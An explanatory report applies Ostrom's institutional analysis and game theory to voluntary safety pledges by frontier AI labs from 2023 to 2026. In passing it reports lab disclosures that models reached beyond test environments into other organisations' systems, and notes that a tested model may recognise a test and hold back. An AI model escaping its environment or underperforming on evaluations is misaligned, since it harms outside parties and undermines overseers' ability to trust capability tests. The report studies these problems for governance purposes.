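# Designing enforceable rules for voluntary frontier lab safety commitments

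## Frontier lab pledges and the seven kinds of rule

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American examples. Since 2023 these companies have made public promises about safety, such as to test models before release or to hold back a model whose dangers they cannot contain. A promise of this kind that no law required the company to make is a voluntary commitment, or pledge. A set of commitments that several firms in one industry make together is a compact, and a company that has formally joined one is a signatory.

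Most of these pledges contain no penalty for a breach, and commentators disagree about how much that matters. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the newest American compact as a path toward a standard of self-regulation. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, as saying that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race between labs will reduce the risks.

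A rule can be both voluntary and enforceable, though arguments of this kind often treat the two as opposites. It is voluntary if companies are free to join it, and enforceable if a company that has joined faces serious consequences for breaking it. For example, nobody has to sign a lease, but a tenant who has signed one must still pay for a window they break.

The penalty does not have to come from a court either. In 1483 the people of Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps, signed articles founding an association to manage their shared pastures and forests. A rule of 1517 barred any villager from sending more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who exceeded the limit and kept half of the money. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described the case in *Governing the Commons* (1990), drawing on research by the anthropologist Robert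 Netting. It was evidence against a common assumption of her time, that people who share a resource will ruin it unless a state takes control or private owners divide it up. The villagers wrote and enforced the rule themselves, and the pasture lasted for centuries.

The comparison is limited because a lab that leaves a compact keeps its models, customers and computers, whereas a farmer who left the Törbel association lost the grazing. A fine binds a lab only as long as leaving would be worse for it than paying, so the design of an enforceable pledge has to account for what a lab would lose by leaving as well as the size of the penalty.

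### The pledges from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Instrument | Who joined | What they promised | Monitor or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | 7 companies, later 16 | Testing before release, security for unreleased models, public reports on capabilities and limits | Neither |
| From September 2023 | Safety frameworks | Each lab separately | Stronger safeguards once a model reaches a given capability | Mostly the lab's own staff and board; no penalty of their own |
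| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 16 companies, later 20 | A published safety framework, with limits on tolerable risk | Neither |
| 29 September 2026 | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (in some reports SpaceX) | Internal controls, an internal check on them, an external auditor, a board committee | An auditor that each company hires; no penalty |
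| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | 9 or 10 companies, 6 to 9 states | Disclosure of risks, some outside evaluation, means of shutting models down | National authorities and evaluators, in general terms; no penalty |
| 4 December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Contributors, perhaps no signatories | Ten statements of value | Neither |

The series began on 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more firms joined that September, and Apple joined the following July. Most of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and nobody had the task of checking compliance. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

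At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further, including Zhipu AI from China and two companies from the United Arab Emirates. They pledged to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also pledged to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. A safety framework is a lab's own policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards.

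Some labs already had a safety framework. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the Seoul meeting. These frameworks consist mainly of conditional commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the lab must put stronger protections in place before it goes ahead. The lab itself writes the conditions, judges whether a model has met them, and may later rewrite them. But the frameworks are no longer purely voluntary everywhere. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish one and follow it, with civil penalties for violations.

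The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities dates from a White House lunch on 29 September 2026. President Donald Trump posted the text on Truth Social under another title, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general). The document has a page of text and a page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control, which build on one another. First, a company should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. Second, an internal team should check that those controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess them. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from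 all of these people and see that the company fixes the problems they find.

Under the agreement, companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. That wording followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball reports that nobody announced a mechanism to enforce it.

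The September text contained no dates either. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies supplied in December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for an auditor to finish its work.

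Reports differ on the name of one signatory. Mascellino and Duball name xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as does *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. According to Stan and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House's December statement lists SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and Musk signed in person, so the two names almost certainly refer to the same lab. But the conflicting lists leave it unclear which legal entity owes the duties. This doesn't matter while there is no penalty, but anyone trying to collect a fine would have to settle it first.

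Published versions of the Paris Call also differ in their signatories and text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six states, ten companies and four civil society groups. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government posted the next morning, lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI. Only the Dutch version includes "verification" among the areas that need urgent results. Both lists include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Google, Meta or xAI.

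The Paris Call mixes firm language with loose. The developers that signed it commit to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable discretion. Their strongest commitment is to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities, but this has force only in countries that have such standards. The signatories also commit in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. On the details, they only recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements for reporting serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation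 mechanism would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the document lacks teeth.

The Dumfries House Principles are even further from a rule. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III called in Scotland in September 2026, and their headings include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable", as reproduced in Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). It is unclear whether anyone signed them. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes the principles as guidelines "developed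 with" the companies. The publisher's own announcement, Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), mentions participants who contributed but lists no signatories, and says the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. The publisher is the best authority on this, and by its account the companies helped write the principles and welcomed them, which is less than promising to keep them.

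### The action situation

The six instruments look much alike, and a word such as "toothless" does not help to tell them apart. Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework, a method for describing how rules shape what people do together, allows finer distinctions. She developed it with colleagues at Indiana University over several decades, and the fullest version is in her book *Understanding Institutional Diversity* (2005).

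The unit of analysis is the action situation, the setting in which participants make choices under given rules and produce an outcome. One example is a lab that has finished training a model and must decide whether to release it. The participants are testers, managers, a chief executive, and perhaps an auditor. Each holds a position that determines which actions they can take. A tester, for instance, can run another test but usually cannot stop the launch. The possible outcomes include a safe release, a delay that loses customers to a rival, and a model that breaks into someone else's network. Participants also differ in how much their choices affect the outcome and in what they know, and the testers know things about the model that the public does not. The costs and benefits of each outcome fall unevenly, since the lab earns the revenue from an early launch while strangers may bear much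 of the harm.

The seven elements are participants, positions, actions, outcomes, control, information, and costs and benefits. Ostrom sorted rules by the element each one acts on, which gives seven kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | What it settles | Example from the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Position rules | Which roles exist, such as member, monitor or judge | The Joint Commitment provides for an internal checking team, an external auditor and a board committee |
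| Boundary rules | Who enters and leaves a role, and on what terms | The Paris Call stays open to new endorsements |
| Choice rules | What the holder of a role must, may or must not do | Each Joint Commitment signatory is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Scope rules | Which outcomes are allowed, required or forbidden | Under the Joint Commitment, models should not hack into systems in unintended ways |
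| Aggregation rules | How several participants' choices become one decision | Under OpenAI's safety framework an advisory group recommends, management decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision |
| Information rules | Who must tell what to whom, and when | Paris Call signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format |
| Payoff rules | Which rewards or costs attach to actions and outcomes | California's civil penalties for a large developer that departs from its own framework; the compacts have no equivalent |

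Ostrom described three influences on an action situation: rules, the physical world, and the character of the community. Once a lab has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall them, even if a rule requires it to. A few chief executives who know each other socially can also settle some matters informally that hundreds of strangers could not.

Choice rules and scope rules are easy to confuse. A choice rule, such as "Hire an auditor by 31 December", prescribes an act, and a copy of the contract shows whether the company has performed it. A scope rule, such as "Your models shall not hack into other people's systems", fixes the result and leaves the means to the company. This is sensible where the company knows its technology far better than any outsider, but the rule can be enforced only if somebody notices the break-in. Choice rules are easier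 to check, but a company can obey one to no effect, for example by hiring an auditor and showing it nothing of interest. A designer will usually want some of each.

Ostrom argued that when a compact has no rule of a given kind, a default takes over. Without a choice rule, participants may do anything physically possible. Without a boundary rule, anyone may take up a role, so any consultancy can present itself as a safety auditor. The Joint Commitment's auditor is supposed to be independent, but the reported terms include no qualification or test of independence. Without an aggregation rule, everyone acts alone. The six signatories of the Joint Commitment agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, but Mascellino's account mentions no vote or other way of settling on one standard. Without one, signatories who disagree would each follow their own standard by default.

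By default, payoff rules let participants keep whatever they can obtain and defend, which is the harshest of the defaults. Suppose a lab skips a promised test, launches a month early and wins customers from a rival that ran the test. Under an empty payoff rule, the lab keeps the customers, and the rival loses business because it kept its word. The lab is a free rider, a firm that benefits from others' restraint without exercising its own. Moral obligation, Trump's phrase for the Joint Commitment, does weigh on some people, but how much depends on the conscience of whoever is in charge.

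The pledges have come to include more kinds of rule since 2023. The first White House commitments consisted almost entirely of choice rules, which called for testing, and information rules, which called for reporting. The Seoul commitments added scope rules in the form of thresholds for intolerable risk. The Joint Commitment added position rules, which gave an auditor and a board committee the job of monitoring. None of the compacts includes payoff rules.

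### Rules in use and rules on paper

A list of what the documents contain can still mislead, because people do not always follow the rules they have written. Ostrom distinguished rules on paper from rules in use, which are the ones participants actually follow and enforce. Her test for a rule in use was whether you would cite it if a colleague challenged you to justify what you had just done. On motorways, for example, police enforce a speed limit somewhat higher than the one posted.

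The Seoul commitments show the gap between the rule on paper and the rule in use. On paper, each signatory had to publish a safety framework by February 2025. xAI published a draft that month, promised a revised version within three months, and released its finished framework in August. No other signatory expelled it and no official fined it. The rule in use was therefore something like "publish a framework when you are ready", and every other signatory could see this.

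A company's internal practice can also fall short of its written policy. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A lab can have an excellent written channel for raising concerns but routinely fail to act on them, and an outsider who reads only the policy won't see that failure. This is one reason outside researchers have begun to score companies' actions against their promises.

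This distinction clarifies what enforceability means. A clause that sets a fine for a breach is only a rule on paper until somebody collects the fine. In Törbel, the official had a reason to collect fines because he kept half the money.

### Three levels of decision

People who make rules also act under rules, and Ostrom distinguished three levels at which they act. At the operational level, people make daily decisions, such as when an engineer runs a test or a manager approves a launch. At the collective-choice level, they make the rules that govern those decisions. At the constitutional level, they decide who may make the rules and by what procedure. The same people may act at all three levels. Constitutional decisions set the terms for collective choices, which in turn set the terms for operational decisions. Rules generally become slower and harder to change toward the constitutional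 level, which is also why people find the arrangements there more dependable.

The Joint Commitment has activity at every level. A signatory's internal team, once it exists, will work at the operational level. At the collective-choice level, company representatives and the task force, under the Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, met in December and turned four undated points into dated duties. The constitutional level is the least visible. According to press accounts summarised in Stan (2026), *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the accord and circulated the draft, and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, though Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos both attended the lunch. These accounts don't indicate that anyone had agreed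 beforehand who could draft the text, who had to consent, or how the signatories could amend it later. An industry can start that way, and Zuckerberg himself called the accord "a start". The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would give rule-making a more settled institution.

A lab's own safety framework differs because one company occupies every level. Its staff apply the framework, its management writes it, and its board decides who may write it. A manager who finds a threshold inconvenient at the operational level can ask for a change at the next level within the same company. A compact between firms makes such changes harder, provided its members have agreed that no firm can alter the rules alone.

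### Ostrom's eight design principles

The seven kinds of rule describe an arrangement without grading it. Ostrom wanted to know as well why some arrangements last. For *Governing the Commons* she compared long-lived cases, among them mountain pastures in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, with others that had failed or remained fragile. She had hoped to find particular rules that the successes shared. The rules turned out to vary too much from place to place, so she looked for more general features behind them and arrived at eight, which she called design principles. Later researchers have tested them on many more cases. In the order in which she gave them:

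1. Clear boundaries: everyone knows who has rights to the resource and where the resource ends.
2. Fit: the rules suit local conditions, and what members put in is in proportion to what they take out.
3. Collective choice: most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitoring: those who watch the resource and the members' conduct answer to the members, or are members themselves.
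5. Graduated sanctions: penalties start small and rise with the gravity and repetition of breaches.
6. Dispute settlement: members and officials have quick, cheap and local ways to resolve conflicts.
7. Recognition: outside governments do not challenge the members' right to make their own rules.
8. Nesting: where the resource is part of a larger system, members organise the work in several layers, with small units inside bigger ones.

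## How a promise is written as an enforceable rule

Monitoring and graduated sanctions both depend on how a rule is worded. An inspector can check whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December, but whether the company was "responsible" is a matter of opinion, and it would dispute a fine for irresponsibility. Ostrom and the political scientist Sue Crawford worked out what a statement must contain to be an enforceable rule.

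### The five parts of a rule

Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions*, published in 1995, broke the sentences that govern behaviour into five parts. Ostrom revised the scheme for her 2005 book. Siddiki, Brady and Frantz (2023), in *The Institutional Grammar*, apply a later version of it to a rule adapted from the regulations that protect New York City's water supply, and the example shows all five parts at work:

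- **Attributes** (who): the owners of existing wastewater treatment plants
- **Deontic** (must, may or must not): "shall"
- **Aim** (what): submit an operations and maintenance plan to the department in charge
- **Conditions** (when and where): within a year of the rules' taking effect, unless the department has granted the plant an exception
- **Or else** (the consequence of a breach): the department will suspend the plant's licence to operate

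Crawford and Ostrom set defaults for some missing parts. A sentence that names nobody applies to every member of the group, and one that gives no conditions applies at all times and places. Leaving out any other part changes what kind of sentence it is.

A sentence that states only who does what and when describes a shared strategy, which people follow because it suits them and they expect others to follow it too. An example is "Frontier labs publish a safety report when they release a model." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar statement about his own company on the day of the White House accord, when he told CNBC, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). This describes OpenAI's current practice, so the company could stop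 the next week without breaking a promise.

A promise becomes a norm when it says what a lab "must" do. Adding an "or else" makes it a rule, which *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework* (Cole, 2017) defines as a norm plus specified sanctions. By that definition, the labs' compacts consist of norms, however firmly they are worded.

Norms affect behaviour. Crawford and Ostrom represented their force by adding a term to a person's payoffs, the delta parameter, for the pride, guilt, praise or blame that follows from keeping or breaking a norm. A "must" can add something even when a company already does what it requires, because the company will find it more embarrassing to stop once it has promised to continue. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the companies were already taking some of the measures they promised in the Joint Commitment.

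### Who stands behind the "or else"

Crawford and Ostrom count a threatened consequence as an "or else" only if it meets three requirements. The people concerned must have decided on it through a recognised rule-making process, so one angry member's threat does not count. A second rule or norm must give somebody the authority or duty to impose it. Somebody must also have the task of checking whether people comply.

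In the water example, the "or else" is a complete sentence with its own who (the department), deontic ("will") and aim (suspend the licence). If the department only "may" suspend the licence, the plant's owner can hope to persuade it not to. "Will" or "shall" gives the official a duty, so an official who does nothing is also in breach.

This raises the question of who punishes the official, and who in turn punishes whoever punishes the official. The chain has to end somewhere, and Crawford and Ostrom allowed it to end in a norm, such as a professional's sense that they should do their job.

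The Joint Commitment has some of these pieces, but they are not connected. When Trump announced it, he said that about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". The committee would have a monitoring role, with no announced power to penalise anyone. He also told reporters that if people did not use frontier models for good, "we are going to nab them", as Duball reports, and he listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could act. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices and so is the federal agency most likely to pursue a company for breaking a public promise. The threat concerned bad actors in general and was not tied to any of the accord's four clauses.

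### Four clauses taken apart

The table below parses one clause from each of four documents. The first is the testing pledge in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The second is the strongest sentence of the Seoul commitments. The third is the Joint Commitment's clause on auditors, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The fourth is from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

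| Element | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Joint Commitment, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Seven named companies | Each signatory | Each signatory | OpenAI |
| Deontic | Must ("commit to") | Must not ("commit not to") | Must, if a "commitment" is a duty | Must |
| What | Test the security of AI systems, internally and externally | Develop or deploy a model | Partner with an independent auditor, who assesses whether controls operate "as intended" | Have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
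| When | Before release | If mitigations cannot keep risks below the company's thresholds | Hiring by 31 December 2026; **missing** for the assessment | Before deployment, once a model reaches "High" capability |
| Or else | **Missing** | **Missing** | **Missing** | **Missing** from the framework; California law supplies one |
| Undefined | How much testing, and which results should stop a release | When a mitigation has failed | "Independent"; "as intended" | "Sufficiently" |

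The White House clause does not connect test results to release decisions, so a company could test a model, discover a serious fault and release it the next morning without breaking its word. Other sentences in the same document are even looser. The companies commit to "prioritizing" research on the risks to society, which almost any budget could satisfy. They also "agree that it is vital" to release model weights only when they intend to and have considered the security risks, but a company cannot breach this wording because it only states an opinion.

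The Seoul clause imposes the strongest duty of the four, an outright prohibition. Its conditions are weak because the company sets the threshold and judges whether its own mitigations keep the risk below it. The prohibition therefore takes effect only when the company concludes that it should.

The words "as intended" weaken the Joint Commitment because the company decides what is intended. An auditor would have to give a feeble control a good mark if it worked as its designers meant it to. The December dates improved the hiring clause, but "aim", the verb Stan reports for the board committee's meeting, is weaker than "must". The accord also includes the remark that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", which contains no deontic, such as "must", and names nobody to carry it out.

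OpenAI's clause is the most complete, even though the company wrote it for itself. Its "or else" comes from California's statute, which sets civil penalties. The state's attorney general has the authority to sue for them but not quite a duty to, because the attorney general chooses which cases to bring.

All four lack definitions. Siddiki and colleagues use a version of the grammar that has a separate category for sentences that define terms, such as one stating that "effluent" means water that flows out of a treatment process. A duty to hire an "independent" auditor barely binds a lab until the parties agree whether a firm that earns most of its income from that lab counts as independent.

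### Acts and outcomes

In the grammar, a choice rule ("run this test before release") and a scope rule ("no release may exceed this level of risk") differ in their aim, which determines what an outsider has to check. A dated record, which anyone can read in an afternoon, is evidence that a test was run, but a level of risk has to be estimated, and for rare disasters the estimate can hardly come from experience. Suppose a scope rule capped the chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000 for each year that a model is in use. By a standard rule of thumb in statistics, if *n* trials pass without an accident, one can be 95 per cent confident that the risk per trial is below about 3/*n*. Showing compliance from the record alone would therefore take some 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe. Labs have to argue from indirect evidence, such as how a model performs in laboratory tests and how well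 its safeguards hold up against people whom the lab pays to break them.

A lab can comply with a choice rule in form only, for example by running the prescribed test badly or ignoring its result. A scope rule doesn't allow this, because the risk is either below the limit or it isn't. However, a lab can still claim to have met a scope rule when it hasn't, and the harder the risk is to measure, the less likely the lab is to be caught.

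New Zealand's building industry had this problem after the Building Act of 1991 introduced a code that stated how a building should perform, for example that it should keep water out, but let builders choose their methods. Builders could hire private certifiers, who approved much of the work. By the early 2000s, thousands of houses were leaking and rotting. The political scientist Peter May, who studied the episode, put much of the blame on weak accountability. The requirement to keep water out was sensible, but too few people had both the means and the motive to check that buildings met it before they leaked.

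### If-then commitments

The OpenAI clause is meant to join the two. It is a conditional commitment, also known as an if-then commitment, of the kind common in the labs' safety frameworks. Holden Karnofsky set out the general form of these commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, such a commitment is a conditional choice rule, in which the "if" belongs to the conditions and the "then" belongs to the aim.

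The form can attract broad political support. People who expect dangerous capabilities next year and people who think such capabilities will never arrive can agree to the same commitment, since the second group believes it will never take effect. The form also fixes the gap in the White House clause by making the test result determine what the company may do next.

The commitment applies only when its "if" condition is met, and at present the lab usually decides whether it is. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines the "High" threshold for biology as a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. To test this, someone has to decide who counts as a novice, how long the novices get, what tasks can safely stand in for making a weapon, and how much help is meaningful. Each decision can change whether a model meets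 the threshold, and the people who make these decisions work for a company that has an interest in releasing the model.

Even when testers are honest, their errors tend to place models below thresholds they have in fact reached. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can do so, but one that fails may lack the ability, may have been given poor instructions or too few tools, or may have recognised the test and held back. Tests also become less useful as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a threshold for automating AI research partly by asking its own staff, because most of the automated tests were no longer hard enough for the model.

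Labs have sometimes acted cautiously when the evidence was uncertain. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology without definite proof. But in both cases the safeguards were ready and the product still launched, so neither case shows much about what a lab would do if crossing a threshold meant a six-month delay. Rugaber and colleagues mention that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns in September 2026, but they do not connect the halt with any threshold.

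Better wording can remove part of the problem. Anthropic's 2025 decision suggests reversing the burden of proof, so that the safeguards apply unless testing has ruled out the capability. An inconclusive test then counts against release. The clause can also name the test and have someone outside the company run it.

### A vague clause rewritten

The Joint Commitment's clause on auditors might look like this as a full rule. The figures are placeholders.

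> *This text is an illustration, and no company has agreed to it.*
>
> 1. A signatory must not release a frontier model until an independent auditor has run every test in Schedule A on it and the signatory has published the auditor's report.
> 2. If the auditor records a failed or inconclusive test, the signatory must not release the model until the auditor has repeated the test and recorded a pass.
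> 3. "Frontier model" means a model whose training used more computation than the amount in Schedule B, and includes any later version that the signatory has trained further. "Release" means giving access to anyone outside the teams that build and test the model. "Independent" means that the auditor holds no shares in the signatory and received less than a tenth of its income from the signatory in the previous year.
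> 4. On the first working day of each month, the compact's secretary must compare every signatory's releases with the published reports.
> 5. Within ten days of discovering that a signatory has breached clause 1 or 2, the secretary must publish a notice naming the signatory and must suspend its vote in the compact until it complies.

A list of tests replaces the words "as intended". Clauses 1 and 2 are choice rules, which anybody can check against a calendar and a web page, but they also function partly as a scope rule because a failed test blocks the release. The secretary must check compliance and act on violations. The rule has an "or else", though the penalty is mild and a lab might well decide to accept it.

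The rule still has weaknesses. The tests in Schedule A may be poor. A small auditor with a single large client could not meet the income test, which might leave very few firms to choose from. A lab whose staff use unreleased models for their daily work would object strongly to the definition of "release", with some reason, because it would stop them from using a new model to fix that model's own faults.

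### The case against precision

Some people would consider this much detail a mistake. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including in safety. A precise rule written in 2023 would have specified tests that today's models pass or fail for irrelevant reasons. California's statute defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, and as training methods improve, developers will build equally capable models that fall below that threshold. Companies also learn to meet the letter of a rule, so a lab with a list of required tests may stop looking for dangers the list doesn't cover.

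Nursing home inspection provides good evidence that broad standards can be applied more consistently than specific requirements. The criminologist John Braithwaite and the psychologist Valerie Braithwaite compared inspection in the United States, which had more than 500 specific federal requirements, with inspection in Australia, which had 31 broad standards about residents' lives, such as whether the home was homelike. The Australian inspectors were more consistent, partly because no inspector can attend to 500 requirements, so each American inspector picked different ones.

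The finding is stronger evidence against long lists than for vague promises. Australia's standards worked when government inspectors applied them by visiting the homes, talking to the residents and arguing over the ratings with one another. A broad standard needs somebody outside the company to interpret it. Otherwise, the company will interpret its own commitment and treat whatever controls it has as "robust internal controls".

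A workable way to keep a compact from becoming obsolete is to fix the duties and allow the numbers to be updated. The main text would state who must do what and what follows if they don't, while the tests and thresholds would go in a schedule reviewed on set dates. Legislators already do this. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and it lets the European Commission change that figure without reopening the Act. California's Department of Technology must advise every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether the statute's definitions need updating.

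Keeping a compact's thresholds in a separate schedule can let members weaken a promise without amending it, as happened during Prohibition in the United States. The Eighteenth Amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them. Congress supplied the details and exemptions in an ordinary statute, the Volstead Act, and Cole notes that it arguably amended the Constitution by doing so. The Act set the limit at half a per cent of alcohol. In March 1933 Congress raised it to 3.2 per cent by weight, and Americans were legally drinking beer in April, eight months before the states repealed the amendment. A compact with a schedule needs some protection against this. It could, for instance, keep the old threshold in force until the members agree on a new one, and bar any change from applying to a model already under test.

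## When breaking a pledge pays

A lab that has signed a clearly worded rule with a stated penalty may still be better off breaking the rule. Whether it is depends on a few quantities, and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes how these quantities combine.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh start from this exchange.

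### Two labs, two choices

Suppose two labs have pledged to test their models fully before release. Every quarter, each lab either takes care or cuts corners. The table shows the first lab's profit for the quarter in invented units, and the same numbers apply to the second lab.

| | Rival takes care | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab takes care** | 20 | −50 |
| **Lab cuts corners** | 120 | 0 |

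If the rival takes care, the first lab earns 120 by cutting corners and 20 by taking care. If the rival cuts corners, the first lab breaks even by doing the same and loses 50 by taking care. This is a prisoner's dilemma: cutting corners pays better in both cases, so both labs do it and earn nothing, although each would have earned 20 if both had taken care.

A race between labs need not take this form. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the danger is high compared with the profit from further development, a firm prefers to stop as long as its rival stops too. In the table, that would mean replacing the 120 with a number below 20. Each lab would then need assurance that the other will stop more than it would need the threat of a fine. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models rivalry between states, also allows the harms of winning to exceed the benefits.

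At the other extreme, labs that see little danger to themselves may not want a pledge at all. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two careful players each earn 59 over the whole race, while two careless ones each earn 68 if they escape disaster. Mutual care therefore earns more on average only if the chance of disaster is above about 13 per cent. Enforcement is needed in the case between these extremes, the prisoner's dilemma, because the labs want the pledge to hold but each still wants to break it.

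### The condition for keeping a pledge

If the labs played this game only once, both would cut corners. But they meet again every quarter, and a lab that cheats now can lose the others' cooperation later. Five quantities decide whether that prospect is enough to deter it:

- *g* is the extra profit from one breach while the others keep their word. In the table it is 120 − 20 = 100.
- *v* is what a working compact is worth to the lab each quarter, compared with having no compact. Here it is 20 − 0 = 20.
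- *p* is the probability that somebody detects the breach, which inspections and whistleblowers can raise.
- *S* is the penalty, such as a fine or a lost contract.
- δ, the discount factor, is the value the lab places now on one unit of profit next quarter.

Suppose that a lab caught cheating loses *v* for good, because the others expel it or abandon the compact. From the next quarter onwards it loses δ*v* + δ²*v* + δ³*v* and so on, which adds up to δ*v*/(1 − δ). It suffers this loss, and the penalty *S*, only if somebody catches it. A lab that cares only about profit therefore keeps its pledge if

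*g* ≤ *p* (*S* + δ*v*/(1 − δ))

The same condition deters a lab that plans to cheat every quarter until somebody notices, because it faces the same choice each time.

None of the labs' compacts has a penalty, so *S* is zero. With δ at 0.9, the future benefits of the compact are worth 0.9 × 20/0.1 = 180. If the chance of detection is 0.25, the expected loss from a breach is 45, which is less than the gain of 100, so the lab cheats. If the chance is 0.6, the expected loss is 108 and the lab complies. The lab breaks even when the chance of detection is about 0.56. A pledge with no penalty can therefore hold if members value the compact and usually notice when someone breaks it.

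Patience matters at least as much as detection. The discount factor, δ, reflects both ordinary impatience and the chance that the race will be over by next quarter. If a lab's leaders think each quarter has an even chance of ending the race, δ cannot be above 0.5. At δ = 0.5, the compact's future is worth only 20, and with a detection probability of 0.6 the lab complies only if the penalty is about 147 or more. The next table gives the smallest penalty that deters a breach in several cases.

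| Chance of detection | Penalty needed, δ = 0.9 | Penalty needed, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 220 | 380 |
| 60% | 0 | 147 |
| 90% | 0 | 91 |

These figures assume that the lab pays the fine immediately. If the lab pays two quarters later and discounts the fine like any other cost, the 147 figure rises to 587. A slow court is least likely to deter labs that expect the race to end soon.

### How large the temptation is

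The gain of 100 is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. The economist Li Gan estimates the temptation to speed up in a model of three labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The labs race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, and a lab that finishes earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize.

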